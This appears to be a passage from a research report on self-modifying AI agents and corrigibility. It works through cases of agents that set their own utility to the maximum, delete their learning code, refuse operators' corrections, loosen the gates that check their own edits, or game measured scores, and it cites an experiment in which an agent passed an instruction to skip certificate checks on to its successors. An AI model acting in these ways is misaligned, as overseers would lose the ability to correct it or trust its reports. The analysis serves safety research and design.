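Some philosophers reject the general argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, point out that an agent which abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. They conclude that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, though preserving them could still be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly chosen desires would bias a rational agent towards preserving them, but wouldn't guarantee that it does. The dispute matters less for an agent built to maximise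 a stated quantity, because such an agent uses the goal it already has to decide whether to rewrite itself.

Hibbard (2012) proved a version of Omohundro's claim in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, a policy chooses both an action and the policy to use next. Switching to a new policy could be strictly better than keeping the old one only if the new policy did better after some next observation. But the old policy would also choose the best available action and next policy after that observation, so no new policy could do better.

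Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. Without the last assumption, an agent that rates a worse program as equal to its own might switch to it.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, drop that last assumption. In their model, each action has two parts:

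aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will use at the next step. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and later acts to maximise it. The agent can make any change at any time. Its utility depends on what happens in the world and not on the rewriting itself.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy maps the whole history to an action, so a robot that revises its belief about θ is still following the same policy. It modifies itself if it changes how it revises that belief.

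The main example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. The agent discovers that, because of a bug, it can instead type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

To illustrate the difference, suppose γ is 0.9 and playing properly earns 0.5 per move on average, while an agent that no longer cares about chess earns 0.1. Continuing to play properly is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

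| Agent | Which utility function judges the future? | Which policy does it expect to follow? | Playing on | Using the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent expects the command to give it a utility of 1 at every step, so it uses the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for such an agent to set its utility to the maximum. Afterwards, the agent may act only to stay on and to keep anyone from changing its utility back.

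The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well however it modifies itself, so it sees no difference between the two options and might use the command, or any other rewrite, by accident. The realistic agent foresees that using the command would lead to one more good move and then a long run of careless ones, worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it does not change its utility function.

The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to also chooses optimally by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The ability to self-modify is therefore harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function.

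The theorem, like the designs against reward tampering, doesn't cover the inputs to the utility function, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. The theorem also applies only to situations that the agent's choices lead to. A successor can have terrible instructions for a situation the agent never expects to reach, so a tester who artificially puts the successor in that situation may see behaviour that the theorem doesn't rule out.

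One advantage of the ignorant agent is that it doesn't resist correction. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat ignorance as a design option. They think the choice between an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function and one that takes them into account depends on whether it matters more to let the user change the reward function or to protect it from accidents. They also suggest that the training algorithm may affect which kind of agent results. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, may tend to produce agents that ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, another such algorithm, may produce agents that take them into account.

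But an ignorant agent that can rewrite itself is also indifferent to becoming a realistic one, which would resist correction. Its objective gives it no reason to preserve people's ability to correct it.

### Would an assistant stop learning?

None of these papers works through the case of an assistance agent, so the derivation below is original to this report. It assumes that R is realistic and that R's utility is H's reward.

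Suppose H has one of two goals. R earns 1 for serving the right one and 0 for serving the wrong one, and it gives probability p to the likelier goal. R can freeze its present guess by deleting the code that learns from H. Or it can keep the code and find out which goal is right, at a total cost c in time, computing and H's attention. Then

- freezing yields p
- continuing to learn yields 1 − c

R keeps its learning code as long as c is below 1 − p. It will give up as much as 0.4 to go on learning when p = 0.6, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. Its objective is the same in both cases, so an agent can preserve its objective and still delete the means of finding out what that objective requires. The deletion is a permanent form of fully updated deference, because the robot can't resume learning without the code.

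The threshold changes with what R expects to happen later:

| R's situation | Freezing yields | Learning yields | R keeps the code while c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 − c | 0.4 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 − c | 0.01 |
| p = 0.99, with a 20% chance that H switches goals before R acts | 0.794 | 1 − c | 0.206 |
| p = 0.99, with 100 tasks that share one goal and a single payment for learning | 99 | 100 − c | 1 |

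In the third row, freezing succeeds if R's guess is right and H doesn't switch, or if the guess is wrong and H does switch, so the probability of success is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2. A robot that treats θ as static ignores the chance that H switches and will therefore discard its learning code too readily if people's goals do change.

R has more reason to freeze when H is unreliable. Suppose H's answer is right 95% of the time and p is 0.96. If she names the less likely goal, R's probability for the more likely one falls only from 0.96 to 0.56, so R serves that goal whatever she says. R therefore gains nothing from her answer, and any penalty for not freezing, however small, is enough to make it freeze.

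If R is overconfident, H bears the loss. Suppose R believes that p is 0.99, but its guesses are right only 60% of the time, and learning lowers the payoff by 0.05. R freezes because it expects 0.99 from freezing and 0.95 from learning, but H gets 0.6 on average.

All this depends on R serving H's reward rather than R's current guess about it. Suppose a designer stores R's best guess as its utility function and replaces it as R learns. R's current goal is "make coffee", and there is a 60% chance that further learning will leave that goal unchanged. A realistic R judges both futures by how much coffee it will make. Freezing the goal is worth 1 and learning is worth 0.6 − c, so R freezes it even if c = 0. Everitt and colleagues mention as a limit of their result that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns has an incentive to become one that doesn't learn. The assistance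 game does better because learning changes R's belief about θ but not its objective.

A builder can also reduce what R gives up by keeping the code. R might reasonably stop asking questions at p = 0.99, but it gains nothing by deleting the code if it loses nothing by leaving the code idle. To test this, the builder could offer R a small bonus in a simulation for permanently switching off its learning, and raise the bonus until R accepts. If R accepts a bonus much smaller than 1 − p, where p is how often its guesses are actually right, then it is overconfident or isn't treating H's reward as its objective.

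### Protecting the mistakes along with the goal

Now suppose the operators realise that H may have a third goal, which they left out of Θ, and want to add it. R gives this goal probability z. Installing the change costs R a little time, worth k. Assume that R would afterwards always identify the right goal among the three, which is generous to the operators. R compares two values:

- accepting the change yields 1 − c − k
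- refusing it yields 1 − c − z, because R then fails whenever the third goal is the right one

So R accepts only if z is greater than k. If z is 0, R has no reason to accept the change even when k is 0, and it has a reason to refuse when k is positive. R judges the change by its own beliefs, as it judges everything else, so it protects the error in Θ for the same reason that it protects its goal. This is true even if the operators think there is a 50% chance that H has the third goal, which would make the change worth about 0.5 to her.

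As with any prior that leaves out the truth, more evidence doesn't help. Hibbard describes a related difficulty with models of the world. An agent can't use its present model to discover that a different one would predict better, since it expects the future to follow the present model. It has to look back at what has already happened, which only helps with possibilities the agent considers.

The human model is even harder for R to correct, because R never observes θ and so can't check the model against data. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designer gets this model wrong, R may treat the operators' request for a change as uninformative.

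The simplest precaution is to reserve some probability for goals nobody has thought of. With z = 0.01, R accepts any change that causes a loss of less than 0.01. The designer still has to tell R how likely such goals are and what to do in that case.

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to make R accept changes whatever it believes about them. The paper proves that any goal can be transformed this way if it doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. An agent with the transformed goal can do the same things in the world as before, but always chooses the versions of those actions in which it accepts updates. The proof requires that accepting an update affects nothing except the chance that the goal survives. In the example, this would mean that k is 0, so a builder who relies on the theorem has to ensure that R loses nothing by accepting an update.

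### Why CIRL can't pose these questions as written

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave R's program out of the state of a CIRL game, so R can't freeze its guess about the human's objective, edit its prior or install a different human model. R keeps its objective because no action in the game can change it. The CIRL theorems are therefore no evidence that a robot with access to its own code would keep its objective.

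To pose the question, someone has to enlarge the game:

1. Add R's program m to the state, including its prior, its human model and its rule for choosing actions, so that m determines what R does and whether it still learns.
2. Let R choose a pair (aᴿ, m′) at each step, as in the 2016 model, where m′ is the program it will run next.
3. Decide whether H can see m.

The last choice matters because H teaches according to how she expects R to interpret her. If R has frozen its guess, it learns nothing when she starts the soup with the tomatoes, and she would do better to cook by herself. If she can't see the program, she may keep teaching a robot that has stopped learning. Because R then knows something she doesn't, the problem becomes a partially observable assistance game.

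Some of the original results also need restating, because the two players now need to know which program R is running, in addition to the state of the world and R's belief about θ. Even with two programs, a learning one and a frozen one, the number of hidden states doubles.

With perfect agents, however, the enlarged game would add very little. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy that rewrites itself has an ordinary counterpart with the same value. If computation used no resources, R's prior were right and no outsider reacted to R's code, R could do just as well without rewriting its program. Rewriting can become worthwhile when one of these conditions fails, as it did with the burden of learning and with Alice.

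### Agents that aren't quite optimal

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this. They consider an agent whose choices at the start may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. If it can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step t onwards, measured at step t, can be as large as

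min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so the second term is everything there is to lose.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, so the agent's total discounted reward is at most 10. It installs a successor that acts perfectly for 44 steps and then does the worst possible thing forever. Measured from the start, this loses only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the agent's tolerance. Measured from step 45, it loses the full 10. With γ = 0.99, the same collapse could come after 688 steps. An agent that can't rewrite itself and stays within ε of the best at every step would never do this, because at step 45 it would again be allowed to lose only 0.1.

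If people care only about the discounted total measured from the beginning, the agent has reduced it very little. But builders often discount the future to make planning easier, not because they think later years matter less.

Other imperfections don't build up like this. Tětek and colleagues show that if the agent optimises exactly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε, its loss always stays below 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. An error of 0.01 in the agent's probabilities can cause a loss of up to about 1.65, a limit that also doesn't grow over time. The losses stay bounded because these agents never install a successor they judge to be worse, and their judgments are nearly right.

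This gives little reassurance about a robot that has permanently adopted a wrong guess about θ, which does harm from the first step. The robot's utility function can be wrong by as much as 1, and the formula then gives a limit of 20, which is more than the largest possible loss.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't say a typical agent would do so badly. They assume the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody can correct it. They leave open whether an agent that understood its own fallibility would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

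Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no check that always finishes can approve all the rewrites that are improvements and no others. Their proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. The result also holds for checks that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

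An agent can stay safe by approving only rewrites it can prove acceptable, but it will then reject some real improvements. It can instead run each candidate for a limited time and compare scores, which always gives an answer, but only about the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of rewrites in which every rewrite raises the measured score and lowers the true score.

An assistance agent's true score depends on θ, which R doesn't know. The builder of a simulation knows θ, so she can score each new version on people and goals that no earlier check has used. A version that passes can still be harder to teach. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent that edits how it learns can maintain its short-term performance while later correction becomes less effective.

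## Checking whether it can still be corrected after it rewrites itself

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls a self-modifying agent "teachable" if, after any series of rewrites that its safeguards permit, it can still update its beliefs and decisions in response to new information from humans, such as corrections, revised rules and new goals.

An agent can lose this ability while its stated objective stays the same. Suppose R still serves H's reward in the kitchen but can edit its own code. Three kinds of edit would make it harder to correct:

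- R changes what it can represent. To save memory, it merges regular coffee and decaf into one category, so H can no longer get decaf by asking for it, as with the bug in Carey's example.
- R changes how it updates, so that H's actions move its belief less than before.
- R changes which edits it accepts. It adopts a rule against any edit that slows it down, and so rejects the patch that would separate the two coffees again.

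The update rule is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose R is 95% sure that H wants tea, and each reach for the coffee tin multiplies the odds on coffee by 7.4, as it does for a noisily rational person with β = 2. After two reaches, R thinks coffee is more likely. If R edits its update rule to count each reach at a tenth of its weight (on a logarithmic scale), H has to reach 15 times, and nobody would notice the change while she still wanted tea.

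An R with an accurate model of the human would expect this edit to leave it worse off, so it would need another reason to make it, such as saving computation. The paper's concern is with agents for which correction interferes with a reward they are already earning. It presents this pressure as a hypothesis and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed system.

### When learning guarantees survive

The argument about teachability draws on an earlier theorem by the same three researchers. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), Wang, Dorchen and Jin ask when an agent that can change its own family of models can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

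Suppose R has to predict from the time of day whether H wants coffee or tea. A simple family of models allows one switch, such as coffee before four and tea after. R could instead use a polynomial of degree d and predict coffee wherever it is positive, which allows up to d switches. These polynomials can fit any d + 1 answers perfectly. With ten answers and a polynomial of degree 9, R therefore learns nothing about the eleventh answer from a perfect fit.

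The largest number of cases that a family can label in every possible way is its VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. Here it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the union of all the families that the agent could reach by its own edits, which they write as G_reach. Their theorem is that a learning guarantee exists if and only if

VC(G_reach) ≤ K for some finite K

The guarantee is that a fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution of cases, to get close to the best model in G_reach with high probability. If R can keep raising the degree whenever this improves the fit, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

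Limiting each family separately isn't enough. A family with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can switch between infinitely many one-rule families may be able to fit anything.

The proof applies a classical result to a new object and describes the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn well despite their very high capacity, so an agent that crosses the boundary loses the guarantee but may still learn. They also assume the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In an assistance game, H picks her examples to teach R and reacts to what R does, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

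A limit on capacity also does not preserve a distinction R needs. If R has merged the two coffees, its family of models is smaller and easily meets the condition. R will then reliably find the best model in that family, but none of the models in it are good.

### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule for approving edits. An edit has to pass both of these gates:

- Validation: the new model's error on a separate set of test answers must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.
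- Capacity: the new family must lie inside a fixed reference family whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured error and true error for any model in the reference family, and τ is a safety margin. Suppose R's current model has a measured error of 0.20, ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the cap allows polynomials up to degree 4. An edit must then lower the measured error by at least 0.05.

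| Proposed model | Measured error | Passes validation? | Passes capacity? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 3 | 0.14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Degree 4 | 0.17 | No | Yes | No |
| Degree 30 | 0.05 | Yes | No | No |

The old model's true error is at least 0.18 and the degree-3 model's is at most 0.16, so the accepted edit is a real improvement. Every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 0.20, R can therefore make at most 20 edits. The builder can reuse the test answers each time, provided she fixed the reference family and the thresholds before looking at those answers.

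The rule needs a lot of data. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of test answers and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With K = 5, δ = 0.05 and the constant set to 1, reducing ε to 0.02 takes about 20,000 answers. With 200 answers, ε is 0.2 and an edit would have to lower the error by 0.41, which is impossible if the error starts at 0.20. The rule could suit a company with many users, but one person can't supply enough answers to approve her assistant's edits to itself.

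### A small experiment on teachability

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* includes a test on a synthetic classification task. One learner stopped training when the sum of its step sizes reached a budget of 2.40, while another continued until the sum reached 5.76. The researchers then gave both the same limited set of corrections and measured how much each improved on corrections that neither had seen.

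| Measure | Stopped at the budget | Kept training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from the corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the parameters | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the generalisation gap nearly doubled and the gain from correction fell by 0.0006. A third learner, stopped just past the budget at 2.56, gained 0.0047, which fits the same pattern. But the spreads are large compared with these differences. The fall in the gain from correction is only about a sixth of its spread, so this is weak evidence that extra training made the learner harder to correct.

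Neither learner rewrote itself. Both used the same family of models and differed only in how long they trained. The paper presents the study as a toy illustration, but it does show that a builder could measure the effect of a fixed set of corrections alongside ordinary accuracy.

### Making the uncertainty permanent

The paper also proposes that uncertainty about human goals should be a feature the agent can't modify, and names CIRL as the precise version of this idea. To enforce the rule, the paper suggests keeping records of every accepted edit and holding regular drills in which people check that they can still change the agent's goals.

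A designer who wants to do this has to decide exactly what to lock. Suppose she forbids R to be more than 95% sure of what H wants. If H errs 5% of the time, then for the earlier action worth +10 or −20, acting at 95% confidence yields 8.5 and waiting for H yields 8.98, so R always waits. When the evidence supports 99% confidence, the lock lowers the payoff by about 0.3 per action. If H errs 20% of the time, R would still act without waiting for H, despite the lock.

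Uncertainty also gives R a reason to defer to H only while R expects to learn something from her. The designer therefore has to protect the code that learns from H and the channel through which H corrects R. The designer should also prevent R from changing the prior or the list of possible goals, but let authorised people change them in case they need repair.

The rule needs more or less protection depending on where the designer puts it. If the 95% limit is part of what R believes, R expects to do worse without it and has no reason to remove it, as long as no other part of R keeps the higher figure. If R believes 99% and a separate rule forces it to wait, R expects to gain 0.3 each time it gets around the rule, or about 30 over 100 actions if it removes the rule.

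The two-gate rule has the same weakness, because its guarantee holds only while the gate stays intact. An agent that can edit the gate may benefit from loosening it, and a second gate that protects the first needs protection too. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully solve this regress. The options they list are a gate that nobody can change, a gate enforced from outside the agent, and a requirement that every edit to the gate preserve the same limit on capacity.

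In their survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping final approval, the power to grant permissions and the power to restore an old version out of the agent's reach. They infer this from cases of tampering and say it still needs testing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that no one has demonstrated a constraint that holds however capable the agent becomes. Controls outside the agent are still the better choice for present systems, since people can at least inspect them without relying on the agent's account.

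### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

An agent that builds a smarter version of itself needs some reason to trust that version. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that the agent can't predict its successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

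Using mathematical proof to make such trust rigorous runs into the Löbian obstacle. Suppose R takes only actions it can prove safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. R can prove that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. But to conclude that the successor is safe, R also needs the principle that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe.

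By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" can already prove X. If R could prove its principle for every action, it could therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself only when it already has the answer. R could give its successor weaker axioms that R can prove sound, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

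An agent that trusts its future selves without any such reasoning can put a task off forever, because a later self can always do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. An assistant could postpone asking H what she wants in the same way, with each version leaving the question to the next.

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers trust their later selves in this sense. The most relevant proof covers an agent that knows the rule by which it will choose its later actions, but not which actions it will choose.

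The proof assumes that each self-modification changes only one future response. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle they set out to respect. So the obstacle can be overcome in principle, but no one has proved that it can be overcome under realistic assumptions.

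### Would a successor inherit the deference?

In an assistance game, R's objective gives it a reason to build successors that serve H's reward. But R defers because of what it believes about H, not because its objective requires deference, so a successor with the same objective and better information may defer less.

Suppose R is 90% sure that an action is good and H errs 5% of the time. Acting yields 7 and waiting for H's decision yields 8.45, so R waits. Its successor can also interpret H's tone of voice, a clue that is right 90% of the time. When the clue is favourable, the successor becomes 98.8% sure and acts without waiting. R would approve of this change because H does better according to R's model. If the model is wrong, the successor inherits the error and gives H fewer chances to catch it.

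R may also build helpers that don't defer at all. Once R is nearly sure what H wants, even a small saving is enough reason to build a helper that can't learn from her, just as it is enough reason for R to delete its own learning code.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* requires every agent that the system creates to receive an exact copy of the system's own safety values, with deference ranked first. The paper proves a limit on the chance of a violation over a fixed number of rounds, even if the system has learned those values with small errors. No similar guarantee follows from the definition of CIRL, which leaves R free to choose its successor's design.

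The copying rule doesn't help once someone has overwritten the values. The paper proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the standard. Someone could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program finishes, and no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In practice this would probably mean many test runs, and a failure that occurs once in a million runs has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests.

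*The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes a more hopeful view to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Training that rewards deference might produce agents that correct their own departures from it, so a roughly corrigible agent would become more corrigible. The paper finds no result that settles the question. In an assistance game, the arithmetic above suggests that R becomes less corrigible whenever its confidence grows faster than its accuracy.

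### What a check on rewrites can guarantee

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check on rewrites can be perfect, and their proof also covers the easier task of finding one improvement in a stream of proposals. No program that always finishes can both find an improvement whenever the stream contains one and never return a bad proposal instead. They add that keeping the check secret doesn't restore the guarantee, because a rewrite that defeats the check still exists, even though it is harder to construct.

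Running a fixed number of proposals for a fixed time in the check restores a guarantee, but only for the measured score. Suppose an agent gets ten tasks right, but always after the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each rewrite makes the agent finish one task within the time limit but breaks another. After five rewrites, the measured score has risen to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

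This matters for assistants because asking H a question takes time, so a check with a short time limit will favour versions that guess. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

Another design accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that this makes it possible to prove properties even of self-modifying systems. Moser and colleagues show that such a check must miss infinitely many real improvements. For an assistance agent, the proof would also have to be about a property people can write down, such as "the new version still updates on H's corrections", because nobody can state θ.

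The impossibility theorems don't cover a check that consults a person. But the person still has to understand what the rewrite does, which gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than she is.

Even a sound safeguard can stop working when the agent changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot's new controller may break the assumptions behind its safety guard, and that a revised reset routine may no longer return the robot to a safe position. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that better performance doesn't show that the agent is still safe.

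Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a flaw passed to later versions of Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another. Some of the benchmark tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, and the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction disappeared only when the benchmark penalised the flaw. This is direct evidence that removing the source of an error may not remove the error, though the inherited change was in the agent's instructions, not in the procedure for improving it.

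*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) monitored a language model that revised its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 rounds. Code quality rose by 18.3%, and average drift stayed below the alarm threshold. This is weaker evidence about agents that rewrite themselves, because the model revised its outputs and not its own learning process. The paper also reports in one place that 27.5% of the tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

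Pu and colleagues recommend comparing old and new improvement procedures by starting both from the same state, with the same tasks and budget. A builder can test teachability in the same way, by changing H's goal in a simulation after each rewrite and counting how many corrections the old and new versions each need before they serve the new goal. In the kitchen, that count would have risen from 2 to 15 while both versions kept making the right tea. She should include some goals that were missing from Θ and have the operators add them, since an agent may respond well to familiar corrections and still be unable to learn anything new.
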